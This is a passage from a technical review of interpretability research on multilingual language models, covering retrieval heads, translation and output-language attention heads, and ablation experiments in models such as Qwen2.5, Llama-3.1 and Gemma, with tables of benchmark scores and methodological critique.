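The heads that copy in only some languages are harder to interpret, since some may barely miss the threshold in the others. *Do Retrieval Heads speak the same language?*, an earlier project report by three of the same researchers (Trivedi, Patel and Han), suggests that such borderline cases are common. It compared English, German and Chinese in the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, where 41 of 58 retrieval heads were common to all three. Most heads that scored above 0.1 were shared, while every head below 0.1 copied in only one or two of the languages, so raising the threshold would probably increase the shared fraction.

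Trivedi and colleagues also found that head rankings were more similar between related languages. In Qwen2.5-3B, the correlation was 0.85 between English and German and 0.58 between English and Chinese. But in the larger study, some heads work in exactly two languages, and relatedness does not explain which two. Excluding Afrikaans, the most common pair was English and Chinese in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and English and Swahili in Phi-3.5. In Llama-3.1-8B, heads that work only in English and Chinese made up 19 per cent of all retrieval heads.

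### The possible link with training data

Patel and colleagues suggest that models trained on more multilingual text share a larger proportion of their retrieval heads across languages. They estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of Qwen2.5's 18 trillion training tokens were not English. They give about 5 per cent of 15 trillion for Llama 3.1 and about 10 per cent of 3.4 trillion for Phi-3.5.

The percentages of non-English training data do not fit the suggestion, because Phi-3.5 had a larger percentage than Llama 3.1 but a smaller proportion of shared heads (42 against 46 per cent). The amounts fit better, because they rank the models in the same order as their proportions of shared heads. Qwen2.5 was trained on 7 to 9 trillion non-English tokens, Llama 3.1 on about 0.75 trillion and Phi-3.5 on about 0.34 trillion. But with only three models, an unrelated quantity has a one in six chance of producing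 that order.

Model size does not seem to explain the overlap in the Qwen family, where the versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters had similar proportions of shared heads to the smallest. In the Phi family, the 42-billion-parameter version had a higher proportion than the small one, but it also has a different design that uses only part of its network for each token. Training otherwise identical models on different mixtures of languages would be a much better test.

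### Heads that link a passage to an answer in another language

A model has to do more than copy when the text is in English and the user wants the answer in German. Patel and colleagues therefore changed the test so that the haystack and the needle were in one language and the model had to answer in another. They used Chinese text when the answer had to be in English, and English text for all other target languages.

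A second language model matched each word of the answer with its counterpart in the needle. When the tested model writes "Spaziergang", a head's score rises if its largest attention weight is on "walk". Patel and colleagues call the highest-scoring heads retrieval-transition heads. Most are in the middle layers, earlier than the language-specific retrieval heads.

A bilingual annotator checked 50 answers in Chinese and found that about a third of the credited steps were wrong, often because the matching model had linked the tested model's own commentary to the needle. These errors may have affected the ranking only slightly, since 23 of the top 25 heads for Chinese stayed the same when GPT-4.1 did the matching. However, both matching models could have made the same mistakes.

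These heads overlap with retrieval heads, although Patel and colleagues describe the two groups as distinct. In each of four languages, 8 to 10 heads were in the top 25 of both groups' rankings, when chance would predict fewer than one. More than half of the top 50 were in both.

The name also implies more than the score measures. Patel and colleagues believe that the heads turn a language-independent representation into words of the target language. The score shows only that a head attends to the right source word at the right moment. A head would also do this if it fetched the word's meaning and left the choice of language to later layers, and the heads' position in the middle layers fits that role well. *Token Alignment Heads* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) identifies heads that link source and target words during translation.

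### Disabling 25 or 50 heads

To find out whether the models need these heads, Patel and colleagues disabled the highest-ranked ones in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and ran four tests. MMLU-ProX has multiple-choice exam questions, and MGSM has school mathematics problems. Both require the model to write out its reasoning. In MLQA and XQuAD, the model gives a short answer from a passage, and its score depends on how many words that answer shares with the correct answer.

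The table gives scores from 0 to 100, averaged over English, Chinese and German, plus Swahili in MMLU-ProX and MGSM. "Transition" is short for retrieval-transition heads.

| Model and test | Intact | 25 random | 25 retrieval | 25 transition | 50 random | 50 retrieval | 50 transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU-ProX | 37.5 | 37.0 | 28.9 | 21.4 | 34.7 | 13.4 | 13.1 |
| Qwen, MGSM | 24.7 | 23.3 | 19.7 | 7.7 | 13.1 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
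| Qwen, MLQA | 17.5 | 18.6 | 13.0 | 9.4 | 17.3 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Qwen, XQuAD | 10.3 | 10.0 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 9.4 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama, MMLU-ProX | 29.8 | 26.6 | 13.4 | 10.5 | 21.7 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| Llama, MGSM | 60.7 | 52.0 | 38.9 | 6.7 | 42.0 | 13.1 | 2.5 |
| Llama, MLQA | 41.8 | 42.8 | 36.9 | 31.7 | 40.9 | 32.4 | 27.4 |
| Llama, XQuAD | 31.7 | 33.3 | 26.4 | 24.7 | 30.2 | 23.5 | 18.7 |

Disabling 25 selected heads of either kind did more harm than disabling 25 random heads in every row, and disabling retrieval-transition heads did the most. The gap was widest for Llama on mathematics, where the average fell to 6.7 with retrieval-transition heads disabled and to 52.0 with random heads disabled. Disabling 50 heads of either selected kind often did similar damage, as expected given that the two sets share more than half their heads.

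The averages hide large differences between languages. In German, disabling 25 retrieval-transition heads cut the MMLU-ProX score from 40.6 to 7.1 in Qwen and from 30.9 to 2.4 in Llama. In Chinese, disabling retrieval heads lowered Llama's score more (from 31.4 to 20.7) than disabling retrieval-transition heads did (to 24.8). In Swahili, disabling retrieval heads also lowered Qwen's score more. The difference was small with 25 heads disabled but large with 50, when Qwen scored 0.3 without the retrieval heads and 11.1 without the retrieval-transition heads.

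MMLU-ProX questions have up to ten options, so a model that guessed would get about 10 per cent right. Scores near zero therefore mean that many responses contained no usable answer. On XQuAD, Qwen scored only 0.8 for Chinese with all its heads intact, so disabling heads could barely lower the score.

### The damage from random heads

Disabling 50 random heads cut Llama's average on MGSM from 60.7 to 42.0, and its Swahili score from 48 to 14.

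| Llama, MGSM | Intact | 25 random | 50 random | 50 retrieval | 50 transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73.2 | 69.2 | 67.2 | 20.8 | 2.8 |
| Chinese | 62.4 | 55.6 | 45.2 | 25.6 | 1.6 |
| German | 59.2 | 56.0 | 41.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Swahili | 48.0 | 27.2 | 14.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

In Swahili, disabling 50 retrieval heads lowered the score by 44 points, but disabling random heads lowered it by 34, so only the 10-point difference can count as evidence that retrieval heads have a special role. The evidence is much stronger in English, where the score fell by 52.4 points with the retrieval heads disabled and by 6 with random heads disabled.

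Disabling random heads may hurt performance in mathematics much more than in reading comprehension because mathematical answers are longer. If each token has a 1 in 200 chance of an error that ruins the answer, a one-token answer avoids such errors 99.5 per cent of the time, but a 100-token solution avoids them only 61 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B are consistent with this. Disabling 50 random heads lowered its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in English, from 43.6 to 37.6 when it wrote out its reasoning, but only from 57.0 to 55.6 when it answered directly.

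The method of disabling heads may add to the damage. Patel and colleagues replace all of a head's attention scores with minus one billion before the softmax, and expect the attention weights to fall to about zero. But softmax weights always add up to one, so equal scores produce equal weights, however low the scores are. Taken literally, the formula makes a head output the average value of all the tokens instead of nothing. A head that normally puts most of its attention on the first token and contributes little would then add irrelevant content. Whether this happens depends on details of the code.

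The damage also depends on which random heads are disabled. In German, disabling 15 random heads lowered Qwen's MMLU-ProX score from 40.6 to 29.9, but disabling 25 lowered it only to 39.6, and disabling 50 lowered it to 35.8. The standard error from the choice of questions is about 0.4 points, far too small to explain these differences. Disabling 15 random heads also hurt Llama's mathematics more than disabling the top 15 retrieval heads, with average scores of 54.2 and 58.7 respectively. Patel and colleagues don't state how many random sets they drew. Results from about 20 sets would show how much the scores vary.

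### Incoherent text and wrong answers

Wu and colleagues found that models with their retrieval heads disabled usually stayed fluent but got facts wrong. When asked for the best thing to do in San Francisco, one model suggested going to the beach. The correct answer, given in a sentence inserted into the context (the "needle"), was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

Patel and colleagues examined whether this also holds in other languages. They took the questions that Qwen answered correctly when intact but wrongly in each of two conditions, one with 25 retrieval heads disabled and the other with 25 retrieval-transition heads disabled. Another language model then labelled the wrong answers as a loss of coherence if they contained nonsense, repetition or loops, and as a failure to retrieve if they were fluent but had missing or false information. The table gives the share of incoherent answers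 on MMLU-ProX.

| Language | Questions | Without retrieval heads | Without transition heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,454 | 10% | 31% |
| Chinese | 1,311 | 7% | 23% |
| German | 1,738 | 13% | 64% |
| Afrikaans | 1,707 | 27% | 83% |
| Swahili | 890 | 84% | 93% |

In one German problem, the model without its retrieval-transition heads correctly judged one statement false and another true, then repeated itself until it reached the length limit. In another, it correctly calculated −9 but did not find that answer among the options.

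The judgements seem fairly reliable. One of the researchers labelled 50 answers without seeing the model's labels and chose the same label for 39. The researcher and the model agreed on 37 of the 40 answers that both placed in one of the two main categories.

There is no random-head control for coherence. This gap matters most in Swahili, where even disabling retrieval heads usually produced incoherent text. Disabling random heads probably did much less damage there, since disabling 25 of them barely changed Qwen's Swahili accuracy on this test (from 22.6 to 22.3).

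If retrieval-transition heads chose the output language, disabling them should often produce sound reasoning in the wrong language. The sorting model's only category for such answers was "other", which also included formatting errors and cut-off text. Only 16 of the 7,100 answers generated with these heads disabled were put in that category. This count could miss many language switches because the correct answer is a letter, so an English response to a German question could still be marked correct and left out of the sample. Running a language classifier on all the responses would show how often the language changed.

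### The shared set itself

Patel and colleagues ranked the heads separately for each language and disabled the top 25 or 50 for the language they were testing. They never disabled, as a group, the heads shared across all five languages (117 in Qwen and 84 in Llama). Many of the disabled heads were probably shared, because the strongest retrieval heads tend to be common to all languages. But the German and Swahili experiments may have disabled partly different heads, so the results do not show how much each language depends on the same heads.

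Trivedi and colleagues came closer to such a test in Qwen2.5-3B. They first disabled the 17 heads that were not common to English, German and Chinese, then also disabled the 8 shared heads that ranked highest in English. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched the needle. Disabling the shared heads as well lowered the English score from 0.93 to 0.85 and the Chinese score from 0.88 to 0.79, but raised the German score from 0.71 to 0.76. They did not disable the shared heads alone, or disable random heads as a control.

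Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, disabled a set of heads shared by five languages, but they tested recall from the model's memory rather than retrieval from the context. Their questions required two facts. To name the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country, for example, the model must first recall Australia and then Canberra. They scored heads with LAHIS and selected those that ranked high in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. From these, they kept only the heads whose individual ablation made the right answer less likely. This left 70 heads in Llama 3.1 70B and 42 in Qwen 2.5 72B, out of 5,120 in each model.

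Mean ablation of all the shared heads together raised the loss on the correct answer by 0.84 to 2.07 in the four languages other than English, which typically divides the answer's probability by 2.3 to 7.9. Twenty random sets of heads from the same layers raised the loss by at most 0.053 on average. The comparison somewhat favours the shared heads, since each was already known to be harmful to remove, but this is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

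Disabling random heads did far less harm here than in the mathematics experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, and several differences between the experiments could explain why. Kim, Choe and colleagues used mean ablation and disabled about 1 per cent of the heads in a much larger model, compared with 5 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. They also measured the probability of a short answer, so small disturbances could not build up over a long solution.

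## Heads shared across translation directions

Translation is useful for finding shared heads because an experimenter can change a text's language while keeping its meaning fixed, or the other way around. Each ordered pair of languages is a translation direction, so English to Hindi and Hindi to English count separately. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 found small groups of heads that matter in most of the directions they tested. The groups only partly overlap because the experiments isolate different parts of translation.

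### Two ways to spoil an example

Lasnier and colleagues divide translation into two subtasks: writing in the target language, and writing something equivalent to the source sentence. They gave models five example translations and a new sentence without any instruction, so the models had to infer the task from the examples. They then corrupted the examples in one of two ways. For an English-to-French prompt, one way was to replace each French sentence with a correct translation into another language, such as Hindi, Russian or Japanese, so the examples still showed that the task was translation but not that the answer should be in French. The other was to replace each French sentence with an unrelated French one, so the examples still showed the target language but not the task.

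Next, they tested how far each head could repair the damage. They ran the model on a spoiled prompt, replaced one head's output with its average over many intact prompts, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct next token:

$$\Delta_h = \log p\left(y \mid \tilde{c},\; o_h \leftarrow \bar{o}_h\right) - \log p\left(y \mid \tilde{c}\right)$$

Here $\tilde{c}$ is the spoiled prompt, $y$ is a token of the reference translation and $\bar{o}_h$ is the head's average output. If the replacement raises the token's probability from 2 to 10 per cent, the score is ln 5, or about 1.6. Heads that score high when the examples hide the language are output-language heads. Lasnier and colleagues use the term "translation heads" for those that score high when the examples hide the task.

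The spoiled examples affect some tokens in a translation more than others, so the researchers measured each head at the position in the reference translation where the intact and spoiled prompts led to the most different predictions. In Google's Gemma-3-4B, measuring at the first token instead gave the same top two output-language heads.

They studied 11 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, translating between English and ten other languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili and Wolof. In Gemma-3-12B, for which they give the fullest results, only five to ten heads stood out, fewer than 1 per cent of the total. These were largely the same heads in all 20 directions, although they base this on the similarity of heat maps and do not calculate the overlap. The scores were lower for Wolof, and in the Qwen models almost no head stood out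 for Swahili, which those models write poorly. Every direction had English as the source or target, so the experiment does not show whether a model uses the same heads to translate between two other languages, such as Hindi into Arabic.

### How separate the two groups are

In Gemma-3-12B, the top 5 per cent of each group have a Jaccard index of 0.13, and in the other models the index is typically below 0.2. The two groups are mostly disjoint, as Lasnier and colleagues conclude, but they overlap more than they would by chance. For two sets of equal size, an index of 0.13 means that 23 per cent of the heads in each set are also in the other. Two random sets would share only 5 per cent, an index of 0.026. Some heads may do both jobs or affect almost any prediction.

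The researchers also tested whether the heads' average outputs are enough to make a model translate. They gave Gemma-3-12B a sentence without examples or instructions, and added the average outputs of 1 per cent of the heads from each group to the residual stream. Translations out of English scored 34.9 BLEU on average. With five example translations in the prompt and no added vectors, the model averaged 37.5, but that figure also includes translations into English, which are usually easier.

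Adding the outputs of only one group of heads produced errors that depended on the group. With translation heads alone, three of five published examples kept the meaning but came out in Chinese or Spanish instead of French. With output-language heads alone, all five were in French and three were good translations, but the other two consisted of the single word "Vrai" ("True"). The signal for French is therefore sometimes enough to make the model translate, perhaps because few other tasks pair an English sentence with a French answer.

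### The same signal in every direction

The method inserts an average over many different sentences, which loses the content of any one sentence, so it cannot show that translation heads carry a sentence's meaning. Whatever remains in the average must be useful for any sentence, such as a signal that the answer should match the question in meaning.

The top translation heads produce similar outputs across translation directions. Lasnier and colleagues averaged the output of the top head in each direction and compared these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Most pairs of directions scored between 0.7 and 0.9. Similarity to the same heads' average output on ordinary web text was close to 0, so the heads do not produce the same vector for all text. For the top output-language heads, similarity was high when two directions had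 the same target language and usually fell to the level of ordinary text when they did not, except for pairs of target languages such as Portuguese and Spanish, or Japanese and Chinese.

Translation signals were also interchangeable across directions. When the researchers combined the output-language signal for one direction with the translation signal from another, the model translated into the first direction's target language about as well as before. Wolof was again an exception. This is stronger evidence that the heads do the same work across directions than their ranking high in every direction, because it shows that a head's output from one direction works in another.

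The vectors can also be converted into scores for every token in the vocabulary, the same way the model converts its final vector. In Gemma-3-4B, the output-language vector for French gave high scores to "French", "Québec" and "à", while the one for Swahili gave high scores to "Tanzania" and "Kenya". The translation vectors gave high scores to unrelated words in many scripts.

### Disabling heads out of English and into English

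Lasnier and colleagues gave Gemma-3-12B explicit instructions about which languages to translate between and set the outputs of the selected heads to zero. Disabling as few as 1 per cent of the heads made translations much worse, though how much worse depended on the translation direction. Disabling the same number of random heads did less harm.

| Direction | Output-language heads disabled | Translation heads disabled |
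|---|---|---|
| Out of English | Sharp collapse, with several languages in one sentence | Slower decline, with repeated source text and poor translations |
| Into English | Slower decline, still in English | Sharp decline, still in English |

In published examples of translation into French with output-language heads disabled, one translation began in French, used "dióxido de carbono" (Spanish or Portuguese for carbon dioxide) and finished in English. Another changed to English halfway through, at the word "said". A third was entirely in English and described the scientific method in general terms instead of translating the sentence. With translation heads disabled, the model kept to French but left out content, reducing two sentences about the aims and methods of science to a remark that science tries to understand the world around us.

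In the two outputs that changed to English partway through, the English part repeats the source sentence word for word. The model could have been falling back on English or copying the English source. The Hindi-to-English results favour the first explanation, because the output stayed in English. If disabling output-language heads made the model copy, the output would often have been in Hindi. Translating between two languages other than English would be a more direct test.

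In translation into English, disabling the output-language heads lowered quality substantially even though the model still wrote in English, so these heads do more than set the language. The drop may come from losing the rest of these heads' output, which zero ablation removes along with the language signal, or from disabling heads that belong to both groups. The selection of heads is also less reliable for these directions, because corrupting the language of the examples has little effect when the model would write English anyway.

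### The same heads in 56 directions

*The Interlingua Hypothesis*, by Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, covers translation directions that don't involve English. According to the hypothesis, a model translates by encoding the source sentence into an interlingua, a representation of meaning that belongs to no particular language, and generating the target sentence from it. It does this largely with the same components that it uses to process and generate text in a single language. If so, the same heads should matter for translation between every pair of languages, and they should also matter in tasks that involve only one language.

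To find these heads, the researchers kept a correct translation $r$ fixed and changed the source sentence in the prompt. They measured how much the model preferred $r$ when the source matched it:

$$M = \log p(r \mid \text{matching source}) - \log p(r \mid \text{different source})$$

Both prompts ask for the same language, so a head that only sets the output language should have little effect on $M$. A head scores high if it carries information about what the particular sentence means, which Lasnier and colleagues' averages leave out.

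Brinton and colleagues estimated each head's effect using attribution patching, the gradient-based approximation that Zhang and Wang examined. They applied it to Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B, with 100 examples for each of the 56 translation directions among English, Spanish, German, French, Turkish, Arabic, Hindi and Hebrew. Forty-two of these directions do not involve English.

The most important heads were largely the same across translation directions. In Llama, some heads ranked in the top 20 of 1,024 in all 56 directions. Of the ten heads with the largest translation-specific effects, nine ranked in the top 30 in every direction, and the tenth did so in 55. In Aya, seven of the top ten ranked in the top 30 in every direction, and the least consistent did so in 50 directions. Across directions, a given head also nearly always pushed the output the same way, either toward or away from the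 correct translation. The strongest heads were in the middle of the network, in layers 13 and 14 in Llama and layers 15 to 20 in Aya.

Some heads might score high because they respond to any change in the source. To check, the researchers compared two source sentences that both failed to match the translation. They also tested copying, where the target was the source sentence itself. The strongest head in Llama had an average effect of 1.08 in translation, 0.20 with two mismatched sources and 0.14 in copying. This head is therefore specific to matching a sentence with its counterpart in another language.

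For each target language, the ablation experiment disabled the ten heads that most favoured the correct translation, averaged over the seven source languages. It used mean ablation, with averages taken from translation prompts. Llama's BLEU scores, like Aya's, fell in all eight target languages. The drop was roughly twice as large as with random heads from the same layers, so about half of it would have occurred with other heads there. The ten heads could differ between target languages, so the experiment did not disable one fixed set in all directions, although the rankings suggest that the sets were similar.

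This intervention removes only what is specific to the sentence and keeps any general signal to translate, unlike the zero ablation in Gemma-3-12B.

### Whether these heads are used outside translation

Brinton and colleagues then disabled the same heads in two tasks that each use one language at a time. GlobalMMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, and MultiBLiMP contains pairs of sentences, only one of which is grammatical. In both tasks they measured a margin, the log-probability of the right option minus that of the wrong one.

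Disabling the ten translation heads reduced the margin more than disabling random heads did on GlobalMMLU, but there was no clear difference on MultiBLiMP. The table gives the average margin over eight languages and how it changed.

| MultiBLiMP | Llama-3.1-8B | Aya-23-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of the intact model | 8.64 | 7.08 |
| Change, ten heads that favour correct translations | −0.092 | −0.026 |
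| Change, ten random heads from the same layers | −0.069 | −0.045 |
| Change, ten heads that work against correct translations | +0.179 | +0.072 |
| Change, ten random heads from the same layers as those | −0.006 | −0.024 |

In Aya, disabling the random heads did more harm than disabling the selected ones. Across both models, disabling the selected heads did more harm in only seven of 16 comparisons, about what chance would give. The effect is also small. At a margin of 8.64, Llama assigns the grammatical sentence about 5,650 times the probability of the ungrammatical one, and disabling the selected heads lowers this ratio to about 5,150.

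Disabling the selected heads lowered the margin in all 16 cases. The researchers argue that this consistency suggests reuse, though they acknowledge that the effect is no larger than that of disabling random heads. The consistency is weak evidence, because disabling random heads also lowered the margin in 14 of the 16 cases. The heads that work against correct translations provide better evidence. Disabling them raised the margin in all 16 cases, while disabling matched random heads changed it little on average and in no consistent direction. These heads clearly affect grammar judgements as well as translation, but their effect may be very general. For example, they may make the model less confident in whatever option it prefers, which would not require a shared representation of meaning.

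The GlobalMMLU result is more favourable to the hypothesis, but it has another possible explanation. If the researchers used the same averages as in the translation test, they inserted output typical of translation into a model that was answering questions. Lasnier and colleagues showed that such averages can be enough to start a model translating. Replacing the selected heads' output may therefore have done more harm than replacing that of random heads because the translation averages interfered, even if the model does not normally use the selected heads to answer questions. Repeating the test with averages from GlobalMMLU questions would settle this.

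The copying control also counts somewhat against the claim that other tasks reuse the translation heads. Copying requires a model to read and reproduce a sentence in one language, yet the strongest translation heads hardly mattered for it. However, a model can copy word by word without representing the meaning, so a task such as paraphrasing would be a fairer test. For now, the experiments give much stronger evidence that the same heads serve many translation directions than that they serve other tasks.

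### Evidence from scores and fine-tuning

The other arguments for an interlingua do not involve heads. Brinton and colleagues predicted each direction's BLEU score from the model's GlobalMMLU scores in the two languages. For Llama, the two scores accounted for 73.9 per cent of the variation between directions, and adding a term for the language pair raised this only to 74.1 per cent. For Aya, the figure was 51.0 per cent with or without the extra term. Translation quality therefore depends mostly on how good the model is at each language, with little advantage for particular pairs. This is consistent with a shared mechanism, but a model with separate heads for each pair would produce the same pattern if all its heads worked equally well.

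They also trained models further on text that was mostly in Xhosa, a language of southern Africa, without translations. Llama's score for translating Xhosa into English rose from 16.84 to 24.81, nearly matching the 24.88 it reached after training on paired sentences. Its score for English into Xhosa rose only from 1.39 to 2.49, compared with 4.25 after training on paired sentences. Better knowledge of a language seems nearly enough for converting it into whatever representation the model uses, but less so for writing it.

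### Shared heads in word translation

In *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the translation of single words in Llama-2-7B. They compared prompts that asked for a translation, such as the Chinese word for "cloud", with prompts in which "Nothing" replaced the name of the target language. Patching showed that fewer than 5 per cent of heads had a notable effect on the answer. Directions with the same source or the same target language shared more than 60 per cent of these heads, and opposite directions between the same two languages shared more than 70 per cent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the heads do not depend on the direction. However, these figures cover only directions with at least one language in common, so part of the overlap could come from heads specific to a shared language.

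Disabling the most important heads for English-to-Chinese translation by mean ablation sharply reduced accuracy, whereas disabling random heads changed it by no more than 2 per cent. Some of the important heads attended to the source word, and others to the name of the target language or the colon before the answer.

Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, separated the task from the language more cleanly. They gave models lists of English words with translations, then shuffled the translations in some lists so that the words were still in French, for example, but no longer matched the English ones. They scored each head by how much its average output from intact lists restored the right answer on the shuffled lists. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads.

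They made such vectors for translation from English into French, German and Spanish. Of the ten highest-ranked heads in each direction, eight were common to all three directions in Gemma-2-2B, seven in Llama-3.2-3B and six in Tiny Aya. Llama-3.2-3B has 672 heads, so three random lists of ten would have about 0.002 heads in common on average.

The vectors also worked for languages that were not used to make them. Adding one to the residual stream raised the correct translation's rank among likely next tokens in ten languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese. For one English word, the tokens that gained most in Gemma-2-2B were the Italian, French, Spanish and Russian words for "password". Similarly, when Lasnier and colleagues added only the output of translation heads, the model produced correct translations in the wrong language. In both cases, the shared signal promotes translation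 without determining the target language.

Laiyk and colleagues removed the vector's direction from the residual stream and left every head in place. Correct translations ranked lower in several languages, but scores on 11 other tests barely changed. The largest change was a 3-point loss for Gemma-2-2B on a set of yes-or-no questions, and scores on knowledge questions in German, Spanish and French changed by at most 2 points. The signal to translate therefore seems to have little use outside translation. The heads that produce it may still have other functions, since each can also write information in directions that this ablation leaves intact.

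### Heads that link each word to its source

A model must also track which part of the source it is translating. In *Token Alignment Heads*, Liu, Han and colleagues (a different group from the one that developed LAHIS) look for heads that do this. Their score, which is similar to the one Patel and colleagues use for retrieval-transition heads, counts how often a head attends most to the source token that corresponds to the translated token.

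In every model studied, translation depended on a small fraction of the attention heads, and these were largely the same for different language pairs. Disabling them sharply reduced translation quality, while disabling other heads at random had little effect. Disabling the translation heads had varying effects on other multilingual tasks.

A summary of the paper on the website Paper Notes gives more detailed figures, but it appears to be machine-written and is therefore less reliable. It reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, most comparisons between the top 20 heads for different language pairs gave a Jaccard index above 0.8, which means the two lists shared about 18 heads. With the top 30 heads disabled, the model reportedly copied the English source word for word instead of producing nonsense. Performance fell by up to about 10 points on some multilingual question sets but hardly at all on XNLI,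 which tests whether one sentence implies another. If these figures are right, the heads help with some tasks besides translation, but not with every task that depends on meaning.

*AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) uses the same score in a system that translates speech while the speaker is still talking. The system uses eight alignment heads per language pair in a Gemma model to tell whether the next words depend on parts of the source that it has not yet received. In a set of test cases, only about 17 per cent of the measured attention went to the source text, and most of the rest went to other parts of the prompt. An alignment head can therefore identify the right source word and still draw much of its input from elsewhere.

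### Why the studies find different heads

Lasnier and colleagues checked whether their method recovered heads from earlier work. In Llama-2-7B, four of Zhang and colleagues' top five heads for English to Chinese were output-language heads. This makes sense because replacing the name of the target language with "Nothing" hides the language as well as the task. Zhang and colleagues' most important head, in the last layer, scored close to zero. In a small Qwen model, Lasnier and colleagues found none of the token alignment heads, which they attribute to the two methods' different aims.

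A more specific explanation is the use of averages. An alignment head passes on information about a different source word at each step, so its average output over many sentences contains little that helps translate any one of them. Inserting that average does not repair the translation, so the head gets a low score even if the model cannot translate without it. Brinton and colleagues' method compares individual sentences and should be better at finding such heads. Both their study and *Token Alignment Heads* examined Llama-3.1-8B, so comparing their lists of heads would show whether the heads that carry a sentence's meaning are the same ones that align its words.

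A head can also be important in several directions but do different things in each. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) studied how models use surrounding sentences to translate words such as pronouns correctly. Some heads helped by linking the same two kinds of token in both English-to-Polish and English-to-Russian translation. Others, including two in EuroLLM 1.7B, linked different kinds of token in different directions, which helped solve different problems.

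## Heads that set the language of the output

Disabling the same heads can have very different effects in different languages. In November 2026, Gandikota and colleagues reported that when they disabled 16 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images, nearly all its German answers turned into English, but all its Chinese answers stayed in Chinese. The English answers were still correct. In contrast, when Lasnier and colleagues disabled target-language heads, the translations often mixed French with English or other languages. Disabling heads important for English had the opposite effect on Mistral-7B, which stopped summarising foreign articles in English.

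### How patching found the 16 heads

Each test image is a strip of four panels with a coloured shape in each, one of them cyan. Gandikota and colleagues asked the model, in English, German, French and Chinese, to name the cyan shape in one word. No prompt said which language to answer in, so the model had to infer it from the question. With all its heads working, it gave the right shape in the right language every time.

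To find the heads that set the output language, the researchers compared pairs of runs that differed in both language and image. For example, one run might pair a French question with an image of a cyan circle, and the other a German question with an image of a cyan star. The researchers copied one head's output from the French run into the German run and measured how much this raised the score of "étoile", French for "star", which neither run would produce without the patch. A head that carried the whole French answer would instead raise the score of "cercle" ("circle"), so a high score for "étoile" indicates that the head carries the language but not the shape.

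They repeated this for all 1,152 heads and kept the 16 with the highest scores, which are all in the second half of the network. They had already chosen the number 16 in an earlier version of the task. Copying all 16 together nearly always changed the language and never changed the shape. Copying them only while the model produced the first token of its answer still changed the language in 90.7 per cent of cases.

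A separate group of 32 heads reads the image. When the researchers copied the outputs of these heads between runs, the answer changed to the other shape in 82 per cent of cases and never changed language. They also converted the combined output of these heads into scores for the words in the vocabulary. For German questions, the highest-scoring word was always the English name of the shape. For French questions, it was the English name in 84.2 per cent of cases and the Chinese name in the rest. The concept the model gets from the image therefore seems to be close to an English or Chinese word already, which would explain why the model answers in English when it loses the heads that add German or French.

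The 16 heads supply information about which language to use, and the last three feed-forward networks use it to produce a word in that language. When the researchers copied the heads' outputs but held those three networks' outputs at their original values, the language changed in only 0.9 per cent of cases.

### Removing the signal and replacing it

Disabling the 16 heads by zero ablation switched 99.6 per cent of German answers and 88.4 per cent of French answers to English, but none of the Chinese ones. Disabling the top 32 or 64 heads raised the French figure to 100 per cent, but every Chinese answer stayed in Chinese. Disabling many more broke the output. Disabling random heads never produced English answers, so general damage does not explain the switch.

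Gandikota and colleagues also replaced the output of each of the 16 heads with that head's average output on English questions about other images. The model then always answered in English, even when the question was in Chinese. Unlike zero ablation, which only removes a signal, this replacement supplies a new one. The heads can therefore switch the output from Chinese to English, even though the model doesn't need them to stay in Chinese.

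Averages from the other languages worked less reliably. Setting the heads to the average for a chosen language produced that language in 77.3 per cent of runs. Switching away from English was hardest and required setting 32 heads instead of 16.

### The second route for Chinese

To find out what kept the answers in Chinese, the researchers disabled the 16 heads in a Chinese run and then copied in one more component at a time from an English run on the same image. The two runs differed only in language, so any shift towards the English word had to come from language information in that component.

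No single head shifted the answer much. Copying the whole residual stream vector at the last token of the prompt produced most of the shift, even when the copying was done as early as layer 4. The first of the 16 heads is in layer 19. The last token therefore holds information about the language of the conversation after only a few layers.

The researchers then disabled more heads, chosen by a separate search for each language. In other tests, they replaced the last token's vector at layer 8 with its average over English questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that were in English.

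| Intervention | German | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 output-language heads disabled | 99.6 | 88.4 | 0 |
| The 16 and 16 additional heads disabled | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| The 16 and 64 additional heads disabled | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| The 16 and 64 random heads disabled | 92 | 85 | 0 |
| Only the 64 additional heads disabled | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| The 16 disabled, layer-8 vector set to English | 100 | 100 | 89 |
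| Only the layer-8 vector set to English | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Chinese, disabling either the 16 heads or the 64 additional ones alone changed nothing, but disabling both groups switched 90 per cent of the answers to English. Either group is enough to keep the model answering in Chinese, so testing them separately would wrongly suggest that Chinese depends on neither. Disabling the 16 together with 64 random heads had no effect on Chinese, so the switch to English was not caused simply by losing 80 heads, about 7 per cent of the total.

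Gandikota and colleagues conclude that the model carries Chinese in two ways. One is through the 16 heads. In the other, many other heads and the late feed-forward networks use language information that the last token already holds after a few layers. They found a weaker version of this second way for French and none for German.

As the last row of the table shows, changing the layer-8 vector alone had no effect even in German, which has no detectable second copy. The 16 heads probably restored the language by reading it from the words of the question, since the intervention changed only the last token.

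### Other images and smaller models

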